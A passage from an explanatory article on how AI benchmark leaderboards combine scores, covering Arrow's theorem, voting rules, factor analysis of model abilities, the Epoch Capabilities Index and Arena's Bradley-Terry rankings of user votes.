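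- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. (Arrow's name for this is universal domain.)
- The result is always a proper ranking, which rules out cycles.
- If one model is ahead of another on every metric, it is ahead in the result.
- No single metric always decides the order regardless of the others.
- The order of two models depends only on which of them is ahead on each metric. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it means that adding or removing a third model never changes the order of the two.

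Pairwise majority does not always produce a proper ranking, and it failed to do so on Formal Logic. Mean win rate always produces one, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included, as happened when Llama-2 was added.

Sorting the models by accuracy alone meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one against letting a single metric decide the order. Arrow called a voter with that power a dictator. This is a serious problem in politics but often harmless in a benchmark, for example when the reader cares only about accuracy.

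The theorem shows that each voting rule will fail on some combination of rankings, so a publisher who chooses a rule also chooses which failure to risk. It doesn't show that failures are common or that every ranking is wrong.

### Other voting rules

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) recommends the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results across all the voters. In the nine-task example, there are 27 pairwise results before S is added. The order P, Q, R contradicts 10 of them and every other order contradicts at least 12, so P comes first. P also stays ahead of Q after S is added. The rule can't always be this stable, because it meets Arrow's other conditions and so must violate independence in some cases. It also doesn't settle Formal Logic, where three orders tie because each contradicts four of the nine pairwise results.

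Finding the Kemeny consensus is also slow. Twenty models can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and no known method is fast in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximated it with a Borda count, which brings back the sensitivity to new models.

On GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE and the multilingual benchmark XTREME, Colombo and colleagues' rank-based method agreed with plain averaging on first place. The two methods disagreed further down, and the system that averaging placed third on XTREME came sixth under the rank-based method. When Colombo and colleagues recalculated the GLUE and XTREME rankings from random subsets of the tasks, the rank-based order changed less than the averaged one. So ranks can be more stable when the tasks change, though averages are more stable when the models change.

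*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) offers eight rules and leaves the choice to the user. Plurality counts only first places. Dowdall gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Copeland takes the number of rivals a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it. Minimax ranks models by their worst defeat. To compare the rules, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. The table shows averages over 50 runs and the number of ties in the full GLUE ranking of 30 systems.

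| Rule | Changes of order on GLUE | Changes of order on SuperGLUE | Tied systems on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 | 0 |

The voting rules whose rankings change least when new systems are added also leave more systems tied. Minimax, for example, is fairly stable, but it leaves two-thirds of the GLUE table without a clear order.

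The choice of rule affected whether AI appeared to have overtaken humans on these language tests, a question many people cared about at the time. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under both Plurality and Dowdall, because humans had the best result on several individual tasks. On SuperGLUE, humans ranked first under Copeland, Plurality and Dowdall.

Rofin and colleagues point out that there is no correct ranking to check the voting rules against, and they advise choosing a rule to fit the need. Plurality suits someone who wants the best system on individual tasks. A rule they call Threshold, which favors systems that rarely come last, suits someone who needs a system that doesn't do badly on any task.

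On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems could each beat every rival by majority if the user chose suitable weights for the measures. The other 12 cannot do so under any weights, so a user who wants a winner of this kind can drop them before deciding which measures matter most.

### What averaging assumes instead

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that combine rankings, so it doesn't apply to averaging scores. A model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding a new model cannot reverse the order of two others. That is why the mean score has zeros in the table above. Averaging also can't produce a cycle.

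Averaging assumes that scores on different tasks share a common scale. A toy example in Colombo and colleagues shows what happens when they don't. Three systems take six tasks, and lower scores are better. System C is best on three tasks and A is best on two, but A has the better total, 16.72 to C's 20.23, because of one task where A scores 10 and C scores 15. On most of the other tasks, all three systems score below 3, so that one task outweighs the rest. Without it, C has the better total, 5.23 to A's 6.72.

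Rescaling the scores helps only if the new scale is fixed. Suppose a publisher gives the fastest model 100 for time and the slowest 0. Adding a slower model stretches the scale and shrinks the gaps between the other models' time scores, which can change the overall order of two of them, as can also happen with mean win rate. Artificial Analysis avoids this by using the fixed numbers 500 and 2,000 when it converts Elo points.

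Even percentages may not be comparable. Zhang and Hardt note that if points are easier to gain on one task than on another, an average rewards progress on the easier one. To combine accuracy and time, somebody has to decide how much accuracy a given time saving is worth. On Formal Logic, GPT-4 was 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and 0.17 seconds slower. Someone who knows the job can usually say which difference matters more, and then doesn't need a vote between the two metrics.

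### Diverse tasks or a stable order

Zhang and Hardt also describe a broader trade-off. The more the order of the models varies from task to task in a benchmark, the more easily irrelevant changes can rearrange the overall ranking.

Their measure of diversity is 0 if the models finish in the same order on every task and close to 1 if the orders look random. They also measured sensitivity, which is how much a ranking can change when other models are added. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the group that would change their order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the list or more. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.61 when sensitivity was the share of model pairs that switched order, and 0.50 when it was the largest move by a single model.

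Adding a model to a benchmark that averages scores can't change the order of the others, so Zhang and Hardt tested these benchmarks differently. They replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls all the models' scores on the task towards chance, which narrows the gaps but keeps the order. In the average, it has the same effect as giving the task less weight, so the test is another way to measure how much the ranking depends on the weights. Across seven benchmarks, the two correlations were 0.96 and 0.77.

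The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six very different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. In the worst case, one of its top 100 models moved about 85 places. SuperGLUE had a diversity of only 0.13, and the largest move by a model was a third of the table.

Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, neither changing the weights nor adding models can alter that order, so a benchmark that repeats one task a hundred times is perfectly stable. Zhang and Hardt add evidence that real benchmarks become much less stable as their tasks become more varied. But they searched for the most damaging change, which is much worse than what a table would go through in a normal month. Their evidence on win rates is also narrower than the count of 11 benchmarks suggests, because 10 of them come from HELM and its sister project for image generators.

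Companies can also change a ranking on purpose, for instance by training a model on the benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies this with the same theory.

### Real metrics follow patterns

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that a benchmark only has to handle the combinations that real metrics produce, and these follow patterns. A larger model, for example, is often both more accurate and slower. If the rankings have enough structure, pairwise majority can meet all of Arrow's other conditions.

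The best-known structure of this kind is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along one line so that each metric has a single best spot, and results on that metric get steadily worse as we move away from the spot in either direction. The MMLU subject Human Aging gives an example, with the models in the order of such a line:

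| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 seconds | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 seconds | 1.000 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 seconds | 1.013 bytes |

The model at the top of the line ranks first on accuracy, the middle one on length and the bottom one on time. With three models, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. Here GPT-4-0613 never comes last, so the rankings are single-peaked. On Formal Logic, each of the three models comes last on one measure, so no such line exists.

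With an odd number of metrics, single-peakedness rules out cycles. When the metrics are ordered by where their best models stand on the line, the middle one here is length, and its best model is GPT-4-0613. Any rival to one side of GPT-4-0613 does worse on length and on every metric whose best model is on the other side, and these metrics always form a majority. GPT-4-0613 therefore beats GPT-4-1106 on time and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106 on time and length, so the full order is GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106.

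That order is coherent but not necessarily good. The most accurate model comes last because it is slower by less than a tenth of a second and its answers are longer by a few hundredths of a character.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, or 3,486 settings in total. In 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The result depends heavily on the metrics. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. Rankings were single-peaked in every subject in 411 of the 415 settings that used only these four, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length.

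The results for individual subjects, with three metrics at a time, show the same thing more clearly:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority gives a proper ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

Majority voting almost never fails in the middle row, but this is largely because two nearly identical accuracy metrics outvote the efficiency metric. Two coding tests cause the same double counting in an equally weighted index.

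Accuracy lacks a majority of the votes only in the bottom row, and there the structure mostly disappears. Random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46% of the time, more often than the real ones, and would give a proper ranking a little over 80% of the time, about as often as the real ones. So the reply to Arrow is correct in principle, but on this data it works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which leaves little disagreement for a vote to resolve.

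Results from outside language models are weaker still. The researchers compared seven older machine-learning methods on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets, by accuracy and two kinds of computing time. None of the datasets gave single-peaked rankings. Single-peaked rankings guarantee that majority voting produces a proper ranking, but it can also produce one without them, and it did on 40 of the datasets. On another 21, one method beat all the others, but there was a cycle further down. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist, the smallest group of methods that all beat everything outside the group. In 18 of those cases, the shortlist was shorter than the full list, and a user could then choose from it by whichever metric mattered most.

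## Whether one dimension of ability can explain the order

Combining rankings is difficult only where the rankings disagree. On HELM's data, majority voting over three measures of accuracy never produced a cycle. If most benchmarks agreed that closely, the choice of weights or voting rule would hardly matter, and a single ranking would keep most of the information in the separate scores. This is the best argument for a league table, and the evidence for it is fairly strong.

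### How much benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used rank correlation to compare how 15 benchmarks order AI models. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation agree on which of two models is better roughly 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

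The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. So predicting a math ranking from a coding test instead of another math test loses surprisingly little accuracy.

Predicting results on left-out benchmarks is a harder test. Lin and Lin's ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with those results. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because they left out whole families of related benchmarks at a time, so the ranking was not based on near-copies of the missing tests.

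### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, lay behind all the scores. Researchers can test such proposals with factor analysis, which uses the correlations between tests to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced them.

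With one factor, the assumption is:

score on test j = λⱼ × g + a remainder

The loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j depends on g. The remainders on different tests are unrelated to g and to each other. If the scores and g are in standard units, the correlation between two tests must equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on g. The first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. Suppose the last two are both coding tests and actually correlate at 0.70, while the other five correlations are as predicted. No set of loadings on a single factor can fit these correlations, because one factor requires the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times the correlation between tests 3 and 4 to equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times the correlation between tests 2 and 4. Here the products are 0.50 and 0.30, so the coding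 tests share something besides g.

Data can refute the claim that a general factor exists. Positive correlations alone do not establish it, because two or three overlapping abilities would also produce them.

Many studies of AI models report a simpler figure from a related method, principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, and the figure is the share of the variation captured. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a share of 90% for 19 models with results on each of five well-known benchmarks. The usual share in human tests is 40% to 60%.

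Other studies use more benchmarks and find lower shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses Artificial Analysis results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It finds that one factor is enough and explains 75% of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the first component explains almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three components are larger than random data would produce.

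These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. When r is 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four tests but 51% for forty.

Studies also disagree about the number of factors. One found a single factor, another two, and a third three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to changes in the set of AI systems that researchers test. A factor describes differences within a group of models, so a new group can have different factors.

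### What could cause a general factor

Even a very good fit does not show that models have one general ability. Krakauer distinguishes g, the general factor, as a summary of correlations from g as a cause of them. Language models could score alike across tests because they share a basic design, because they learned from much the same text, or because newer models are better at everything.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look almost the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them.

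A reader who wants a summary of how models do on common kinds of work can ignore this question, because one number summarizes the scores equally well in both worlds. The question matters for unusual work. A model with a high general score should also do well on a task that no developer has prepared for if we live in the deep world, but there is no reason to expect that in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual follow the general score, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

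### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats ability as one dimension and gives each model a single capability score. It also avoids a problem with plain averages. Most models have results on only a few benchmarks, so a plain average would favor models tested on easier ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible combinations. The formula is:

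score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b, called the benchmark's discrimination, is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

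Models that never took the same test can share a scale. In a small example, benchmark E is easy, benchmark H is hard, and both have a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on E | Score on H |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested |
| Y | Not tested | 27% |
| Z | 88% | 12% |

By the formula, Z is 2 units above the difficulty of E and 2 units below that of H, so H is 4 units harder than E. X is 1 unit above E, and Y is 1 unit below H, which puts Y 3 units above E. Y is therefore 2 units above X, although its raw score is 46 points lower.

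A computer program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by choosing the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of a unit.

The scale can cover many years because easy old tests and hard new ones can stay in the same calculation. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both get about 0% on a very hard math benchmark, but results on easier tests separate them. Artificial Analysis's main index loses this comparison between older and newer models each time it replaces its tests.

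This makes the index somewhat less stable. If a new model did almost as well on H as on E, the estimated difference in difficulty between them would shrink. That could put X ahead of Y even though neither had any new results. Like mean win rate, the method therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Epoch AI acknowledges that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new data, and requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

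Ho and colleagues checked how well the formula reproduced the scores. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. They also compared capability with time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Pooling many narrow tests can evidently give a better guide to performance on longer tasks than most of the tests do alone.

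### The index in late 2026

The public version of the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

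Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) presents a version that can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Under this version, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. "More capable" here means higher on the single scale, so these percentages are not the chances that Astra is better at a particular job.

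Tim H (2026) objects to the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The original formula illustrates the problem. Its curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless someone replaces it with a slightly lower number. With a slope of 1, replacing it with 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

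### What the single score leaves out

If the formula fitted perfectly, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, because a higher capability always means a higher predicted score. Any real disagreement between benchmarks therefore appears as gaps between predicted and actual scores, and Ho and colleagues found a pattern in those gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

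Epoch AI's *Claudiness* analysis used principal components to look for a single dimension of ability. The first component covered about half the variation in the data behind the index, and all its benchmark weights were positive. The second had positive weights on tests of agents and computer use, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard math. The five models with the highest scores on this second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

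By Epoch AI's own test, this second component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. The analysis also filled in missing results using the scores of similar models, which could hide some unusual strengths. But the pattern has reappeared in newer models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the index down by field after Astra's release:

| Model | General | Math | Software engineering |
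|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

The three columns use the same scale, so Astra's math score of 170 means that it does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170. Astra was first overall and in math but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A software firm choosing between the two by overall rank would have picked the weaker model for its work.

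### Rankings that carry over to new data

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings on different grounds. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks has been the order of the models because the order, unlike the scores, carries over to new data.

His evidence comes mostly from image recognition in the 2010s. Popular models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, however, varied between datasets, even similar ones.

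In those experiments every design learned from the same training data, but language models do not. Each company chooses its own data, mostly in secret, and one model may have been trained on far more material resembling a test than another. Hardt compares the models to students who have prepared differently for an exam. He proposes giving every model the same training on the task before testing it.

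*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math problems. The models ranked differently on the two sets before any further training. The researchers then trained each model on one example and let it practice on the remaining questions before the final test. Afterwards, the two rankings were much more similar.

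This result supports the case for a general factor because it shows that some disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. But comparing two sets of math problems is a mild test, and equal training may not make rankings in math and video understanding agree. The result is also more useful to a researcher than to a customer. A researcher choosing a model to train further wants to know which one will be best after training. A law firm that will use a model as it comes benefits from the developer's preparation, so it has no reason to want a ranking that removes the effect of that preparation.

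### What lies behind one large leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these questions. It covers more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, math, science and general knowledge. The researchers had each model's answers to individual questions, so they could test whether questions from different benchmarks depended on the same abilities.

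They compared six possible structures. The misfit figure in the table measures how badly each structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. The prediction figure measures how well each structure separates right from wrong answers in data held back from the calculation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
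| Independent factors | A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind all six | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that drives six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six related abilities and no general one | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
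| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the separate abilities are related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure, which has low misfit and ties for the best prediction. In effect, it adds one term to a formula like Epoch's:

probability of a right answer = σ(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)

Here g is general ability, sₖ is the ability specific to benchmark k, and b is the question's difficulty. The two a's are how much the question depends on each ability. General ability rose strongly and consistently with model size. The ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark did not rise with size and depended mainly on how the model was tuned.

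The bifactor structure is still an approximation. All six structures underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. Some of the flexible ones also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit does not show that each benchmark measures the ability it is named after.

Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by g alone, after adjusting for model size, type of tuning and who submitted the model. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement, was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models kept their order. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in that group.

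That is a bigger change than the overall correlation would suggest. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of the top 1% in place. The leaders' positions on this board apparently depended much more than the average model's on things that the adjusted ranking leaves out.

Hardy and colleagues call this sensitivity to noise, but some of what they removed is not noise in the ordinary sense. Differences between contributors partly reflect better data and training methods, as they note, and skill at following instructions is useful to almost everyone. The adjusted order ranks models more narrowly, on general ability, so a user could reasonably prefer one of the 39 or so models that dropped out of the top 1%.

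The results also may not apply to the leading models of late 2026, because the leaderboard covered earlier open-weight models, many of them altered or merged copies of a few originals.

### Why one dimension can sort the field but not its leaders

Benchmarks agree well enough for one score to predict most results, yet the best models change places from test to test. Both can be true because the correlation between benchmarks depends on how much the models being compared differ in ability.

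Suppose scores on two benchmarks, both in standard units, correlate at 0.9 across all models. A model's score on the second benchmark is then 0.9 times its score on the first, plus a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, roughly half the 0.9 standard deviation of the part predicted from the first score.

Now keep only a group of leading models whose scores on the first benchmark are a quarter as spread out. The predictable part shrinks to a quarter of 0.9, or 0.225, while the remainder stays at 0.44. If u is the group's spread as a share of the whole field's, the correlation within the group is:

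r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.46. The last column below assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Spread of the group | Correlation between the benchmarks | Pairs of models in the same order on both |
|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half as wide | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth as wide | 0.20 | 56% |

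The benchmarks and the models themselves do not change between the rows. Among models with nearly equal general ability, one dimension cannot explain most of the small differences that remain. In the bottom row, using the first benchmark to predict which of two models will score higher on the second is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Lee's figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index show the same thing. Astra scored 6 points higher in math than in software engineering. That difference is small compared with Astra's 36-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no plausible mix of math and software would put the older model ahead. But it is three times Astra's 2-point general lead over Fable 5.1, so which of those two ranks higher depends on the kind of work.

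Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. One benchmark's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Most people choosing a model are comparing a few recent ones, for which the published median correlation of 0.73 is probably too high.

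On four benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer connects this drop, the "fall" in the paper's title, with the arrival of models specialized in reasoning. But a narrower range of scores would also lower the share and may explain part of the drop, since newer models were already close to the maximum on some of the tests. The later group contained only four models, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

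The formula assumes that the remainder is as large among the leading models as in the rest of the field. If companies increasingly specialize, it could be larger among the leaders, and the benchmarks would agree even less at the top than the table suggests. A new model can also pull far enough ahead to make the single score informative again. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by five points, which is more than twice Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 but still less than the gap between Astra's own math and software scores.

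## How a single order treats users who want different things

A benchmark's answer key settles which answers are right, but when people vote on answers instead, they may disagree about what a good answer is. For example, one person may want a short reply to a medical question while another wants every detail. Arena combines both people's votes into one score per model, so its ranking depends on how it handles their disagreement.

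### How Arena turns votes into scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a score, β, and predicts a vote from the difference between two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead.

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For any set of scores, the formula gives each vote a probability, and multiplying these together gives the likelihood of the whole record. If there are only two models and A won 57 of 100 votes, the best scores give A a 57% chance of winning a vote.

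With more models, the scores usually can't match every result. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their votes, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. Under the formula, scores that matched the first two results would give A a 69% win rate against C. The best-fitting scores give 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for A against C.

Arena then multiplies β by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant to get Elo points. For a gap of D points, the formula becomes:

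probability that the higher model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 50-point lead, 10^(50/400) is 1.33, so the odds are 1.33 to 1 and the chance of winning is 1.33/2.33, or 57%.

| Lead in Elo points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 54% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Adding the same number to every score changes none of these predictions, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets one by keeping an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

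The site originally used the Elo method from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It later switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which are fitted to all the votes at once. This makes sense because a fixed AI model, unlike a chess player, does not improve between games. *Chatbot Arena* gives better statistical estimation as the reason for the switch.

Arena compares some pairs of models more often than others, so it gives each vote less weight the more often its pair is compared. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when the comparisons were spread evenly over the models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. Reweighting corrects for pairs that are compared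 too often, but it can't make up for missing votes.

When every pair of models counts equally, Bradley-Terry ranks models by total wins, as a Borda count does. Adding a third model can therefore reverse the order of two others, as it can with mean win rate.

### The average voter

The formula has no term for the person voting or the prompt, so it treats every vote as a noisy reading of one shared opinion. A 60–40 result could mean that everyone prefers A's answers 60% of the time, which would make A a reasonable choice for anyone. It could also mean that 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, which would make A the wrong choice for four people in ten.

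Even when Arena visitors disagree, the scores can still correctly summarize their average preference. The ranking is a good guide to which model a random visitor is likely to prefer on a random prompt. A company building a chatbot for the general public might want to know this.

The average visitor to Arena differs from the average person. In the first 240,000 votes, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%, so Polish speakers' preferences could hardly affect the order. Arena's visitors also change over the months, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, so a model's score can change because different people are voting.

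### Two populations with the same results

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an average can serve a minority. It compares two populations choosing among six models, a to f.

| Population | Share of users | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | abcdef |
| Divided | 40% | fedcba |
| Mixed | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

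In the divided population, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each of the 15 pairs by 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f. Someone in the 40% who tries the top three gets their three least favourite models, starting with the worst, while their favourite is ranked last.

The mixed population produces the same 60–40 result for every pair, so it gets the same ranking. The top three serve these users very well because they include everyone's favourite, which is model a for 50% of users, b for 30% and c for 20%. Model f, which 40% of the divided population love, is everyone's fourth choice here.

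More votes would not help tell the two populations apart, because they would still match on every pair. A different formula would not help either if it used only the share of votes each model won against each rival. The populations differ in whether the same people who prefer f to a also prefer f to b and c. To find out, a site has to link several votes by the same person.

### Making room for a minority

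Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test called local stability from research on electing committees. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to every model on the list. A ranking passes the test if its top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on are all stable.

In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c. The limit for a top three is a third of users, so the ranking fails. Moving f to third place fixes this, because everyone's first choice is then in the top three.

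That repair would put f in third place, even though 60% of users think it is the worst of the six models. The list would mislead anyone who reads it as an order of quality, since third place no longer means third best for the average user. The test also doesn't help people who look only at the top of the table, because the limit at k = 1 is 100% of users, which allows any model to come first.

The researchers build a stable shortlist in rounds. They find a small group of models that suits many users, add it to the list and set aside the users who are now well served. They then repeat this for the remaining users, with smaller and smaller groups. One way to get a full ranking is to build shortlists of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and stack them. Another is to add one model at a time, choosing each for the users the list still serves badly.

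The mathematical guarantee is weak. With high probability, no more than about 16/k of users will prefer an excluded model to every model on a shortlist of k. For a shortlist of ten, that limit is 160% of users, so it rules nothing out. Building a ranking from shortlists that double in size raises the 16 to about 64. The one-at-a-time version has no strong guarantee. The case for using these methods on a table of ordinary length therefore rests on their test results.

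For their main test, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulation from a set of votes that Arena released in 2025. They took the 20 highest-ranked models in that data and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a cluster of like-minded users. They then varied how much users differed within a cluster.

| Variation within clusters | Where the Bradley-Terry ranking fails | Where the new rankings fail |
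|---|---|---|
| Low | Top 4 and top 5 | Nowhere |
| Medium | Top 5 | Nowhere |
| High | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The new methods worked as intended, but the existing Bradley-Terry ranking also did well. It failed at only one or two cutoffs, even when the researchers had built tight clusters into the population. In the paper's sample rankings, all three methods put Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The simulation can't show whether real users are more or less divided than prompt categories.

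Using the methods on the live site would be harder. They choose which pair to show a user from that user's earlier answers, so nobody can simply run them on Arena's existing votes. In one run, the one-at-a-time version drew 74,150 simulated users and asked some for as many as 45 comparisons. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, while a real visitor may want short answers at one time of day and detailed ones at another.

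### Would five rankings be better than one?

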